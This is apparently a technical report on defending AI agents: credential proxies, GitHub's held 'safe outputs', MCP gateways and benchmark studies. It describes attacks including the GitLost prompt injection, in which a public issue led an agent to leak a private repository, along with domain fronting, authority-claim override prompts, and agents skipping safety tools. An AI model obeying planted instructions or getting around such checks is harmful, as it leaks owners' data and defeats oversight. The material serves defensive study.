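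Allowing a domain allows every function behind it, which is a problem with other services too. In late 2026, the default allowlist for Anthropic's cloud sessions included all of `*.amazonaws.com` and Google's `storage.googleapis.com`, presumably because development tools download files from them. Anyone can rent storage from either company, and a domain check can't distinguish a customer's storage from an attacker's. Anthropic's proxy also screens for malicious requests, so the allowlist isn't the only protection. Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, warns of a similar risk with `github.com`, where agents could send out stolen data through user-uploaded content.

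Anthropic could fix its own interface fairly easily because it issues the tokens. For another company's service, a proxy can remove any credential the agent supplies and insert the right one. The invented GitHub function does this by setting the `Authorization` header, so an attacker's token in that header would never reach GitHub. But some storage services accept a signature in the web address, and a proxy would have to check for that separately.

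### Misusing a credential the agent can't see

Credential injection prevents an attacker from stealing the key and using it later from another machine, but a hijacked or mistaken agent can still use the key through the proxy, which adds it to any request that passes the rules.

Posting a comment on GitHub can trigger larger actions, even though it looks harmless. With Anthropic's auto-fix feature, Claude watches a pull request, repairs failures and may reply to reviewers from the user's account, with a label that identifies the replies as coming from Claude Code. Some companies have automated jobs that start when someone posts a particular comment, and such a job might deploy new servers. Anthropic therefore advises customers to check their repository's automation before using auto-fix, and to consider leaving it off where a comment can trigger a deployment.

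The token stays hidden throughout, and the proxy receives an ordinary comment on a repository that the agent is allowed to use. Whether posting a comment is low-risk depends on what other software does with it, which neither the proxy's rules nor the token's permissions specify.

### The cost of reading encrypted traffic

A proxy has to decrypt a request before it can add a key, check a path or parse GraphQL. Cloudflare does this by giving each sandbox its own certificate authority, a temporary issuer of certificates that the sandbox is set up to trust. When code in the sandbox connects to GitHub, the proxy presents a certificate in GitHub's name from this authority. It decrypts the request, applies the developer's function, and forwards the request over its own encrypted connection. The authority's private key stays outside the sandbox.

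Some programs don't work well with this kind of interception. Bun, which runs JavaScript and installs packages, has known problems with the proxy in Anthropic's cloud sessions. Interception also lets the proxy read everything in the traffic, including secrets unrelated to the task.

A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic is simpler but easier to bypass. By default, the proxy in Anthropic's sandbox software for local use allows or blocks a connection based on the host name that the program supplies. In domain fronting, a program names a permitted host when it opens the connection and a different one inside the encrypted request. If the same content delivery network serves both hosts, the request may reach the second. Anthropic recommends a decrypting proxy for anyone who needs a stronger guarantee.

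Isolation can also hide the agent from the people who are supposed to watch it. Many companies run security software on employees' computers, but Anthropic found that this software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs and read them afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### The proxy as the weakest part

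After their own allowlist proxy failed, Anthropic's engineers advise other developers to be wary of components they build themselves. This advice is hard to follow for anyone who wants credential injection, because each company needs its own rules for which requests should get a key, and someone has to write them.

Cloudflare reduces the amount of new code by handling the interception and certificates itself, but each customer still writes the functions that decide what to allow. Even short functions are easy to get wrong. In Cloudflare's announcement, the example that permits a list of hosts forwards a variable, `newRequest`, that the code never defines. That mistake would probably make the request fail, which is safe. Leaving out the path check in the GitHub function above would be much harder to notice, because everything would still work, but the agent could write to every repository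 that the token covers.

A central proxy is also a more attractive target than any single sandbox if it holds credentials for many users. Customers who run Claude Code's cloud sessions on their own infrastructure can provide Git credentials in other ways, such as creating them for each session. A token that covers one repository and expires with the session limits the damage from a mistake in the agent, the proxy or the policy.

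## Writes that are held and checked before they are sent, 2026

A proxy that adds a GitHub token outside the sandbox hides the token from the agent, but it still sends each permitted request immediately. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents as automated jobs, instead holds the agent's writes until the agent exits. A separate job then checks and sends them. GitHub calls these held writes "safe outputs".

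GitHub (2026) announced a public preview of the system on 11 June. The jobs run unattended and do work such as correcting documentation, adding tests or sorting bug reports. Because nobody is there, a permission prompt would be useless, and the delay from holding and checking writes matters little.

### Planning for an agent that misbehaves

In *Under the hood*, a post from March 2026, GitHub describes its threat model. It assumes that an agent, whether buggy or hijacked, will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels, and abuse the channels it is supposed to use.

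Agentic Workflows run on GitHub Actions, the company's older system for automated jobs. By default, every program in a job can read the job's secrets and contact any host. This is convenient for scripts that do the same thing every time, but it lets a hijacked agent do a lot of damage.

GitHub therefore runs the agent in its own container, behind a firewall and without secrets. Other containers hold the keys to the model and the MCP servers, a form of credential injection. But an agent without secrets can still flood a project with pointless issues or fill its comments with objectionable links, and safe outputs are meant to limit that kind of harm.

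GitHub's *Security Architecture* states that the design depends on the operating system's kernel, the container software, the firewall and the MCP gateway all working. It excludes attacks on the hardware or through indirect signals such as timing. GitHub also warns that staging writes doesn't make up for wrongly allocated permissions, a limitation that mattered within a month of the public preview.

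### From a tool call to an issue

A repository's owner writes a workflow as a text file, with settings at the top and plain-language instructions for the agent below. A compiler turns the file into an ordinary Actions workflow. The settings for an agent that investigates bug reports might include:

```yaml
safe-outputs:
  create-issue:
    max: 3
    labels: [automated]
  create-pull-request:
    max: 1
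```

The compiler gives the agent a tool for each type of write the owner has listed. With these settings, the agent has no tool for closing an issue or merging code. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes what happens when the agent tries to open an issue, for example about a fault it has found behind a broken login button.

1. The agent, which has only read access to GitHub, calls `create_issue` with a title, a description and a temporary identifier, `aw_login1`.
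2. An MCP server in a separate container compares the call with the tool's schema. If a required field is missing, the server returns an error and the agent can try again.
3. The server appends one line of JSON to a file and tells the agent that the call succeeded, although no issue exists yet.
4. The agent exits. Actions stores the file as an artifact, which is a file attached to that run of the workflow.
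5. A new job, with permission to write issues, downloads the file, checks the request and sends it to GitHub.

The line in the file looks like this:

```
{"type": "create_issue", "title": "Login button does nothing", "body": "Clicking it has no effect on the sign-in page.", "temporary_id": "aw_login1"}
```

The writing job runs its checks in a fixed order. It validates the format, counts the requests of each type, cleans the text, filters links, checks the target repository and replaces temporary identifiers. A request that fails any of these checks never reaches GitHub.

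If the agent asks for four issues and the cap is three, the job refuses all four, because GitHub doesn't want to leave a set of changes half done. In the current software, the MCP server also checks the caps when the agent calls a tool, so the agent normally learns about the limit in time to adjust. The job's later count still matters, because an attacker might alter the file after the server writes it.

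The target check limits requests to the workflow's own repository unless the owner has listed others. For comments, the job by default also takes the issue number from the event that started the workflow and ignores any number the agent supplies. If issue 17 started the run, a hijacked agent can't use the run to comment on issue 3.

To clean the text, the job removes hidden comments and zero-width characters, which people can't see but another agent might read. It also deletes links that use unusual protocols and stops the text from notifying users whom the owner hasn't approved. If a comment starts with a command such as `/close`, the job puts a backslash in front of it, because some repositories run automations in response to such commands.

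Cleaning is much less effective at protecting confidential text. GitHub masks secrets registered with Actions and searches for strings that look like keys, but it acknowledges that this can miss new formats. The specification also exempts code blocks from cleaning. A private source file pasted into an issue as a code block could therefore pass unchanged unless it contained a recognisable key.

Once GitHub assigns the issue a number, say 42, the job replaces `#aw_login1` with `#42` wherever else the agent used it. The job also adds a footer that links to the run, so a maintainer can see which workflow wrote the issue.

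### The pull request takes a longer route

To propose a fix, the agent edits its own copy of the code and commits the change there, which changes nothing on GitHub. It then calls `create_pull_request` with a title and a description that includes "Fixes #aw_login1". The code change is passed on as a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.

The writing job checks the patch's contents and size, and whether it touches protected files. It cleans up the branch name and adds a random suffix so that branches from different runs don't have the same name. Then it pushes the branch and opens a draft pull request, whose description now points to issue 42.

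Such a pull request doesn't start the project's automated tests by default, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. This keeps the agent's code from running before anyone has read it, but the reviewer sees no test results unless the owner turns the tests on.

### A second model reads the record

A detection job runs between the agent's job and the writing job, and uses a model to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and requests outside the workflow's purpose. If it finds any, the workflow stops before writing anything. Owners can add conventional scanners to this job, such as TruffleHog, which searches for keys.

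By default, GitHub uses the same AI engine for detection as for the agent, with different instructions. An attack that works on one may therefore be more likely to work on the other. The detection job also receives only the recorded requests, the patch and the original instructions, not the live repositories, so it may be unable to identify an ordinary-looking paragraph as coming from a private project.

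The specification also describes a warn mode, in which the response depends on the type of write. The writing job cancels a suspicious merge and turns a suspicious push to an existing pull request into a new pull request. But it still publishes a suspicious issue or comment, with a prominent warning and the label "agentic threat detected". The warning can help readers ignore bad advice, but if the post contains a leaked document, it mostly draws attention to the leak.

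### Keeping the agent away from write access

Four requirements separate the agent from the writing job:

- The agent's job must have no permission to write to GitHub.
- Requests must travel through artifact storage, never through a network connection, a shared folder or an environment variable.
- A writing job must have only the permissions its operations need, so a job that creates issues can't change code.
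- The agent must have no way to obtain the writing job's credentials at any point during its run.

GitHub also states these requirements in formal notation. Slightly shortened, the one about the agent's permissions is:

> permissions(agent job) ∩ {issues: write, pull-requests: write, contents: write, …} = ∅

Since ∅ is the empty set, the line means that the agent has no write permissions. GitHub can check this without running the workflow, because the compiled file lists the permissions of every job. This is easier than checking a proxy's rules, where finding a gap may require working out what every allowed path does.

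The specification is less clear about the MCP server that records the requests. Its main diagram shows this server with no access to GitHub's API, but a threat description that GitHub added on 23 September 2026 says the server holds a GitHub token and runs Git commands in a workspace where the agent can write. An agent could plant a folder there whose Git settings identify it as a different repository or name a program for Git to run. GitHub's countermeasures include checking a compiler-generated list of folders before searching the workspace, and reading only one Git setting during that search. Even so, some of the trusted software still works on files the agent can change.

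Other changes that summer stopped the agent from controlling information it had no reason to control. In August, GitHub began requiring its software to discard any field that isn't in the tool's definition. In September, it specified that requests to change labels must, by default, apply only to the item that started the workflow.

The specification now lists more than 40 types of output, most with their own rules. This is far from Anderson's ideal of a checkpoint small enough to test completely. An owner who enables only two types exposes much less of the checkpoint's code to the agent, which is a good reason not to enable outputs until they are needed.

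### From preview to live writes

All safe outputs are staged writes, but GitHub uses "staged mode" for something narrower. In this mode, the agent works as usual, but the writing job prints a preview of its changes instead of making them. According to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the preview appears in the workflow run's summary and includes every title, text and label, as well as the changed lines of a pull request.

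An owner can preview one type of write while others go live:

```yaml
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
  create-pull-request:
    staged: true
```

Here the workflow posts real comments but only previews pull requests. GitHub recommends starting in staged mode and triggering the workflow with a real event. The owner reads the preview, adjusts the instructions or settings, and repeats until the output looks right, then turns staged mode off.

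Checking that a few previews look right is a weak test for rare failures. If an agent did something harmful in one run out of 50, ten previews would all look fine about 82% of the time. Attackers may also have no reason to target the workflow until it can change something.

Turning staged mode off doesn't send the writes that the owner has just approved. The agent runs again on the next event and may produce different writes, which the owner hasn't reviewed. With staged mode off, code waits in a pull request for approval, but an issue or comment appears as soon as it passes the automated checks. InfoQ's *How GitHub Is Securing Agentic Workflows in Modern CI CD Systems* overlooked this difference when it described all changes as subject to approval before they take effect. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a workflow can now also merge a pull request automatically once the pull request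 meets set conditions, though GitHub labels this experimental.

A preview can also leak data. GitHub lists public Actions logs among the places where private data can leak. If a workflow in a public repository previews an issue containing a private file, anyone who can read the run's summary can presumably read the file too.

### The most that one run can do

Caps allow a calculation that doesn't depend on how often the agent goes wrong. Suppose an attacker controls the agent completely. If the writing job works correctly, the damage from the agent's writes in one run can't exceed:

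> worst case = (cap × damage per write) for each type of write, added together

The damage figure has to be the worst damage a single write of that type could do, not the average. The table uses invented figures for a workflow that handles bug reports in a public repository and can't read anything private. Most of the damage is staff time.

| Type of write | Cap per run | Worst damage per write | Most damage per run |
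|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an issue | 3 | $20 | $60 |
| Posting a comment | 1 | $50 | $50 |
| Adding labels | 5 | $2 | $10 |
| Opening a draft pull request | 1 | $200 | $200 |
| Total | | | $320 |

A company can decide whether it can afford $320 without estimating the chance of an attack. It can also see that halving the cap on issues would change the total little, while removing the pull request would cut it by more than half.

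The caps apply to each run separately, so an owner who relies on the calculation also needs to know the number of runs. If every new issue starts the workflow, a stranger who opens 40 issues in a day could cause up to $12,800 of damage without exceeding any cap. A daily limit on AI credits can indirectly limit the number of runs by stopping further agents from starting.

A cap also counts requests regardless of their size, so one request to add labels can add ten by default, and one pull request can change many files. Some types of request have a generous default cap or none. GitHub lets a workflow close ten pull requests per run by default and sets no limit on code scanning alerts, which report possible security flaws.

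The $2 figure for labels could also be badly wrong, because adding a certain label, like posting a comment, can start another workflow, which might publish software. GitHub lets owners block labels by pattern for this reason, and gives the example of names that start with `~`, which projects often use as triggers. An owner has to know about such automation before estimating the damage.

The most important number in the table is the damage from a comment, because it depends on what the agent can read. If the agent could also read a private repository whose disclosure would cost $50,000, a single comment could do $50,000 of damage, so lowering the cap from three comments to one wouldn't prevent that loss.

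GitHub acknowledges this kind of gap as a residual risk of prompt injection: "Agent may generate legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content within configured limits." It recommends monitoring, looking for unusual activity and periodic review, which may reveal a leak sooner but can't undo it.

### GitLost: one comment was enough

On 7 July 2026, researchers at Noma Security disclosed an attack of this kind, which they called GitLost (SiliconANGLE, *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories*, 2026). The attacker only had to post an issue in a public repository.

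The workflow started when someone assigned an issue, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). The agent read the attacker's issue, which contained instructions to fetch the contents of a private repository and post them as a comment. The agent then posted the private repository's README under the public issue. Both repositories belonged to the same organisation, according to *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*.

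The data took much the same path as in the Invariant Labs attack 14 months earlier, but came out in a comment instead of a pull request. GitHub's default cap of one comment per run would not alone have stopped the leak. Cleaning would probably have found nothing to remove, because a README is ordinary text.

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treated the problem as a flaw in the product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributed it to the workflow's configuration. The second view is right that the agent needed access to a private repository to leak it. But it is easy to mistakenly let a single run read a stranger's issue, read private files and post public comments, and a compiler can check for that combination.

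Noma's researchers said GitLost could not be fixed in code, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. That seems right if a fix must stop a model from ever following hidden instructions, but software can still block the sending of private data to a public place, as FIDES does.

GitHub's specification now requires such a rule. When a workflow can process private data, the gateway must by default restrict writes to public destinations. In strict mode, the default, the compiler rejects any attempt to turn the rule off; otherwise it only issues a warning. GitHub added this threat to its specification on 29 September 2026, in an entry that doesn't mention GitLost. It had already promised in March to add controls based on a repository's visibility.

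GitLost demonstrated one attack on one configuration. No independent test seems to have measured how many attacks safe outputs stop or how much legitimate work they block. The specification rates many of the protections as "high" or "medium", but these ratings are the designers' own judgements, and GitHub still lists a formal test suite as future work.

### What the agent gives up

The agent has stopped running by the time its writes take effect, so it can't respond if one fails. Suppose it asks to create an issue with the label `login`, but the repository has no such label. The MCP server accepts the request because its format is valid, and the problem appears only when the writing job runs. An agent with direct access could have read the error and chosen another label.

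GitHub has added several ways around this. Checks at the time of the call catch mistakes that don't depend on the repository's current state, such as a comment with more than ten user names. Temporary identifiers let the agent link to an issue that doesn't exist yet. The agent can also make one write depend on another, so that, for example, the job posts a comment announcing a repair only if it has opened the pull request.

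If that pull request fails, the job also skips every write that depends on it. But the job doesn't undo writes that have already succeeded, so an issue it created before the failure stays open. GoEx, by contrast, tried to undo earlier steps. The agent still can't choose its next step based on what GitHub returns, such as trying a different repair after the tests fail.

The wait is harder to judge because GitHub's specification gives no performance figures. Every write has to wait for the agent to finish, the detection job to run and the writing job to start. If GitHub is limiting requests, the writing job can retry for another seven minutes before it fails. These delays don't matter to a maintainer who reads the results the next morning, but they would frustrate a user in a chat who has asked for one comment.

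Someone may also push new code to the repository while the agent is still reviewing the old version. GitHub handles this by attaching the review to the version the agent saw. Other writes may arrive too late, such as a suggestion about a bug that a colleague has just fixed.

Describing every operation in advance takes work as well. GitHub's support for Jira, a tool for tracking tasks, can create an issue, edit its summary or description, add a comment and add a label, but it can't change an issue's status, assign it to someone, attach a file or remove a label. A team that needs one of the missing operations has to write its own job and checks.

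Custom jobs can also take real actions in staged mode. GitHub passes each job a setting that marks the run as a preview, but the job's developer has to write the code that responds to it. In GitHub's example, a job that would send a Slack message checks for the setting and prints the message instead. If the developer forgets that check, the job will send a real message during the preview.

### Which other services suit staged writes

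GitHub has extended safe outputs beyond code hosting to Azure DevOps and the task trackers Jira and Linear. Operations in these services resemble opening a GitHub issue, in that the agent can write the whole request in advance and the result rarely has to appear within seconds.

A cap works better there when the workflow's owner, rather than the agent, chooses the destination. For Linear, the owner fixes the team that receives new issues and the existing issue that the agent may comment on or update. For Jira, the agent supplies the key of the issue to change, so a hijacked agent could choose any issue that the Jira credential covers. This makes a narrow credential more important than a low cap.

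Email suits the mechanism because a message is complete before it is sent, and most messages can wait a few minutes. A separate job could limit the number of messages, restrict recipients to existing customers and remove unfamiliar links, but it would still have difficulty recognising a confidential paragraph. A person should probably approve messages to outsiders, at least when the agent has access to private material.

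Among payments, refunds are the best suited to being held and checked before they are sent. The job can look up the original purchase, send the money only to the customer who paid, and reject any amount above the price. This firmly caps the damage per write, so the worst-case total is unusually reliable. Buying from a shop is less suitable because the price or stock may change while the request waits.

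Uploading a new file to a file store works well if the job blocks overwrites and controls who can see the file. For calendars, an agent can easily stage a reminder for one person, but arranging a meeting may take several rounds of proposals and replies, each of which would need a separate run.

Holding a database write for checking works only if the agent can write out the whole change beforehand, such as a script that corrects a known list of addresses. A job can test that script on a copy of the database and count the rows it would alter. In much database work, though, each step depends on the result of the one before. An agent that has to insert a record, read the number the database assigns and use it in a calculation needs a live connection, or a test copy where it can work freely before anyone applies the finished change.

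## Gateways for tool calls and how well they work, 2026

A gateway suits an agent that can't wait while its writes are held, because the gateway checks each tool call as it arrives and immediately forwards the ones it permits. Agent Security Index's directory page *MCP gateways & scanners*, last updated on 9 November 2026, listed 17 products, 12 of them at least partly open source.

### One call through a gateway

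This invented policy covers two agents at the same company. One sorts bug reports and the other repairs code:

```yaml
profiles:
  bug-sorter:
    list_issues:         {repo: acme/website}
    create_issue:        {repo: acme/website}
  code-fixer:
    get_file:            {repo: acme/website}
    create_pull_request: {repo: acme/website}
```

When the bug-sorting agent opens an issue, a typical gateway takes these steps:

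1. The agent identifies itself with a key or a signed token. The gateway verifies it and finds the profile that belongs to it.
2. The agent asks which tools exist. The GitHub server offers many, including one that merges pull requests, but the gateway returns only `list_issues` and `create_issue`.
3. The agent calls `create_issue`. The gateway compares the tool's name and the repository with the profile.
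4. If the call passes, the gateway attaches the real GitHub credential and forwards it. Otherwise it returns an error, and GitHub receives nothing.
5. GitHub's reply comes back through the gateway, which can scan it for planted instructions before the model reads it.
6. The gateway logs the caller, the tool and the decision, including refusals.

Products differ in how much of this they do. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway from Tuskira that trims the tool list, checks each call and adds the credential. The feature list of agentgateway, another open-source product, also includes limits on how fast an agent can make calls. According to the Agent Security Index, agentgateway began inspecting tool results by default only in version 1.7.0, released on 27 October 2026, so companies that relied on earlier defaults presumably skipped this inspection (step 5).

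A log is useful after an attack only if the attacker couldn't rewrite it. The gateway that Son built into an experimental operating system adds a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous record to each new one, so altering an old record breaks the chain of hashes. But the chain starts again at every reboot, so it doesn't link records from before and after.

### Why a gateway hides tools and also checks calls

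Hiding a tool doesn't stop an agent from calling it. A stranger's issue could mention `merge_pull_request` by name, or the model could guess that such a tool exists. Without the check in step 3, the gateway would forward the call. Hiding tools also doesn't restrict the arguments an agent can pass to the tools it sees. The bug-sorting agent can see `create_issue`, so it could name `acme/payroll` as the repository.

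Checking alone would stop these calls, but hiding the tools also keeps their descriptions from the model, which reads the description of every tool it can see. A malicious server can put instructions in a description, and they may influence the agent even if it never calls that tool. Long tool lists also increase expense and delay, and an agent that sees forbidden tools will waste turns trying them.

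### Written instructions compared with a proxy

A simpler alternative to a gateway is to show the agent every tool and tell it in writing which ones it may use. Uppala compared the two in *Prompts Don't Protect* (May 2026). He assembled 507 tool descriptions and tagged each with a domain, such as payments, analytics or developer. Each agent had a signed token stating its role, and a policy file listed the tags allowed for each role. The gateway showed an agent only the tools with tags allowed for its role and checked the tags again at every call.

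He then wrote 200 tasks that tempted an agent to use a tool from the wrong domain. Some asked for the forbidden operation directly, while others implied it, hid it behind a harmless first step, or claimed special authority. In one, an analytics agent received a message from someone who claimed to be the chief financial officer and wanted to override the access controls and refund $5,000. Each model's list had between 71 and 182 tools unless the proxy had filtered it. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

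| Model | No rules | Written list of permitted tools | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of authority were particularly effective against Claude Haiku 4.5. It chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without rules and in 22% with the written list.

The middle column probably exaggerates the problem, because Uppala's software forced the models to call a tool every time, so they couldn't refuse. In a follow-up, he made tool calls optional and gave the models 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With only the written list, Haiku made no call in 99% of cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama, both small models from 2024. The requests were different, so the two sets of figures can't be combined, but they suggest that Haiku follows written limits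 much better when it is free to decline.

The proxy's zero follows from its design and isn't really an experimental result. It holds for any model as long as the tags are right and nobody has stolen the key that signs the tokens. Uppala also excludes attacks through malicious tool descriptions and cases where an agent passes work to another agent with wider permissions.

In this study, a violation means using a tool from the wrong domain. The Invariant Labs leak needed only developer tools, so the proxy would have allowed it unless the proxy's operator had written finer rules, like the repository rules in the invented policy above.

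Filtering also affected how well the models handled permitted requests. On 140 of these, Llama's success rate was 77.9% with the written list and 82.1% with the proxy, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. Haiku's was about 19% either way. The proxy never refused a permitted call in this test, so Uppala attributes the differences to the change in the tools the models could see.

### The time a check takes

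Uppala reports that the proxy adds under 2 milliseconds per request, which is true of the median (1.5 milliseconds), but one request in 100 took more than 4.4 milliseconds. He measured how long the proxy took to return a tool list on a single machine, so a busy gateway on a network would be slower. Even so, the delay is tiny compared with the time the model takes. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) reports that the median tool call took at most 0.57 milliseconds with a controller and a simulated service, while each request to the model took 4.6 seconds.

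Judging what a call means takes much longer than comparing names. In Son's gateway, the rule-based checks and the log entry take about 11 microseconds per call, while having a language model classify the call as safe or dangerous takes around 358 milliseconds with one of the models he tried. However, removing the model check cut the gateway's F1 score from 0.789 to 0.357 on 101 test prompts. (F1 combines the share of dangerous calls caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect.) A gateway that relies on a model also needs a rule for when the model is unavailable. Son's gateway refuses every call in that case, which is safe but stops all the agents.

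### How seven gateways changed task success

*GATEWAYBENCH* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared seven gateways in their default configurations. Amazon's AgentCore, Agentgateway, LiteLLM and Lunar MCPX give the agent the full list of tools at the start. Enkrypt, Strata and Bifrost instead give it a few tools for finding the rest. With Strata, for example, the agent describes what it needs, reads the details of a matching tool and then calls it.

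The main experiment used 150 ordinary tasks in customer management, finance and travel, along with 300 attacks. The researchers repeated everything with 500, 1,000 and 1,500 irrelevant tools added, drawn from 11,118 real tool descriptions. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and the stronger GPT-5.4. Automatic judges inspected the final state of the simulated services, so an agent couldn't pass just by claiming it had finished.

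With GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's kit for agents, the results were:

| Gateway | What the agent sees first | Tasks completed, no extra tools | Tasks completed, 1,500 extra tools | Indirect attacks that succeeded, no extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore | Full list | 85.3% | 85.3% | 48.7% |
| Agentgateway | Full list | 86.7% | 87.3% | 46.0% |
| LiteLLM | Full list | 87.3% | 82.7% | 46.7% |
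| Lunar MCPX | Full list | 89.3% | 78.0% | 47.3% |
| Enkrypt | Discovery tools | 86.7% | 85.3% | 38.0% |
| Strata | Discovery tools | 82.0% | 82.7% | 33.3% |
| Bifrost | Discovery tools | 86.7% | 88.7% | 21.3% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that gateways with a full list of tools lose task success as the number of tools grows, while those with discovery tools don't, but their figures only partly support this. With GPT-5.4, two of the four full-list gateways lost no task success, and Lunar MCPX accounts for most of the average decline. With GPT-5.1, task success also fell for the gateways with discovery tools, by an average of 5.5 points in one agent program and 3.8 in another.

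The researchers also report that discovery tools overtook full lists at 1,500 extra tools, by an average of 2.3 points. Each figure comes from a single run of 150 tasks, so the difference is three or four tasks and could easily be chance.

The effect of a long list on token use and speed is much clearer. With GPT-5.4, full-list gateways used an average of 8,300 tokens per turn with no extra tools and 233,300 with 1,500, or about 150 more tokens for each extra tool. With discovery tools, the average rose only from 9,100 to 12,600. Discovery tools slowed tasks with short lists from 20.8 seconds to 30.1, because the agent had to search first, but they sped up tasks with 1,500 extra tools from 64.1 seconds to 38.7.

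But few agents need 1,500 tools. A gateway that filters the list by profile would show the bug-sorting agent only two, and a full list that short is quick and cheap. Adding a search tool to a full list doesn't seem to help. GPT-5.4 used the one AgentCore offers in only 19 of 1,800 runs.

### Which attacks the gateways affected

Half of the 300 attacks were direct, meaning the user's own request was malicious. The other half were indirect. In 102 of these, the malicious instruction arrived through a tool, and in 48, in data the agent read while working.

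With GPT-5.4 and no extra tools, direct attacks succeeded about 44% of the time with full lists and 45% with discovery tools. For attacks through data, such as a poisoned GitHub issue, the two averages stayed within about three points of each other. The kind of gateway mattered only for attacks through tools, which succeeded 45 to 54% of the time with full lists, depending on the number of extra tools, and about 31% with discovery tools.

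Bifrost did best, letting roughly 20% of attacks through tools succeed. It shortens parameter descriptions to save tokens, and as a side effect the agent often doesn't see the malicious text. An attacker who knew this could probably place the text somewhere that Bifrost keeps. Enkrypt also uses discovery tools but let about 41% of these attacks succeed.

Results for the weaker model need more care:

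| Agent, no extra tools | Tasks completed, full list | Tasks completed, discovery tools | Indirect attacks that succeeded, full list | Indirect attacks that succeeded, discovery tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's kit | 87.2% | 85.1% | 47.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's kit | 75.3% | 47.5% | 60.5% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw | 86.7% | 71.8% | 42.5% | 15.6% |

The 19.6% in the second row is weak evidence of good security because the agent failed at most tasks, ordinary or malicious. With Enkrypt, GPT-5.1 skipped the discovery steps and called tools that didn't exist. It completed 23.3% of ordinary tasks and 11.3% of indirect attacks. Running the same model in OpenClaw, a different agent program, raised task success with all seven gateways. Strata with OpenClaw is a more convincing example of good security, because the agent completed 80.7% of ordinary tasks and 18.7%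 of indirect attacks succeeded.

Zheng and colleagues tested how gateways present tools. Their attack rates show that a gateway left on its default settings protects against rather little. The rates don't measure how much a strict access policy would stop, because the team didn't write any policies like the invented one above.

### Rules that refuse legitimate work

Stricter rules can reduce attacks further, but how much ordinary work they block depends on the task. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns a company's written policies into checks on tool calls. In a simulated airline, when an agent tried to cancel an ineligible booking, the checks blocked the call and the agent could choose another step. Without them, it would have cancelled the booking and failed the task. With the checks, the chance of getting a task right five times in a row, divided by the chance of getting it right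 once, rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

On AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test CaMeL and FIDES, the same approach reduced ordinary task success by up to 76 percentage points. The largest drops came where legitimate work looked just like an attack.

Rules about exact arguments cause smaller problems. The two controllers in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* compared each call with permissions based on a known correct solution. They checked 1,012 calls and refused 40 that weren't aimed at anything an attacker wanted. Most of the 40 differed from the solution in a detail such as a date, a title or the name of a chat channel. A company doesn't have known correct solutions for its agents' work, so its rules must be looser or they will be wrong more often.

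Rules can also miss a step that the agent skips. *ShadowBench-MCP* (2026) measured how often an agent completed a task by an unintended route, such as by skipping a safety tool. One model took unintended routes in 29.2% of cases when it chose tools for efficiency, and in 4.2% when it chose them with the policy in mind. A gateway that checks each call separately can't detect a skipped safety call. It would need to keep a record of the session and refuse the later call until the agent had made the safety call.

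Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that an agent may learn from a refused request that a protected record exists, and can then reveal this in a later, permitted call.

### Servers that can't tell which agent is calling

The gateway identifies the bug-sorting agent as the caller, but the MCP server behind it often doesn't. Huang and colleagues call this problem caller identity confusion, and found insecure authorization in 2,846 of 6,137 servers.

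Their breakdown shows several kinds of failure:

| Behaviour | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorization check | 1,279 |
| One check, with the result stored and reused | 242 |
| Checks during use that are incomplete or rely on remembered state | 1,639 |

Some servers appear in more than one row. The breakdown also lists 2,554 secure servers, which together with the insecure ones makes 5,400. The other 737 seem to have gone unclassified. Among classified servers, the insecure share was therefore about 53%, higher than the reported 46.4%.

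Popular projects did no better. Of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, a measure of user interest, only 23 were secure. In a test on 100 projects, the researchers' software missed 8 to 10% of authorization checks, so some servers in the first row probably have such a check.

A company with a gateway is still at risk if calls can bypass it. Suppose the code-repairing agent has authorized the GitHub server, and the server stores that authorization. A script elsewhere on the company's network can then call the server directly and open a pull request, although no profile permits it. Even correct gateway rules can't stop this, because the gateway never receives the call. The company can prevent it by making the server accept connections only from the gateway.

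If all the agents share the server's credential, GitHub would still record their actions under the same account, and only the gateway's log would show which agent opened a particular pull request. Giving each profile its own credential fixes that and lets GitHub enforce different permissions for each agent.

### Flaws in the gateways themselves

A gateway that holds credentials for many agents has to be safer than the servers it protects. Docker disclosed a serious flaw, CVE-2026-55887, in its MCP Gateway on 16 June 2026. CERT-Renater's *Argument injection via OCI image label YAML in Docker MCP Gateway* (2026) reproduces Docker's advisory.

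Docker's gateway runs each MCP server in a container, which is supposed to isolate the server from the rest of the machine. It starts the container from an image, a package of files with a label that describes the server. The gateway should have read only the description from this label, but it also accepted container settings, including which of the host's folders the container could reach and which user it ran as. It copied these settings into the command that started the container.

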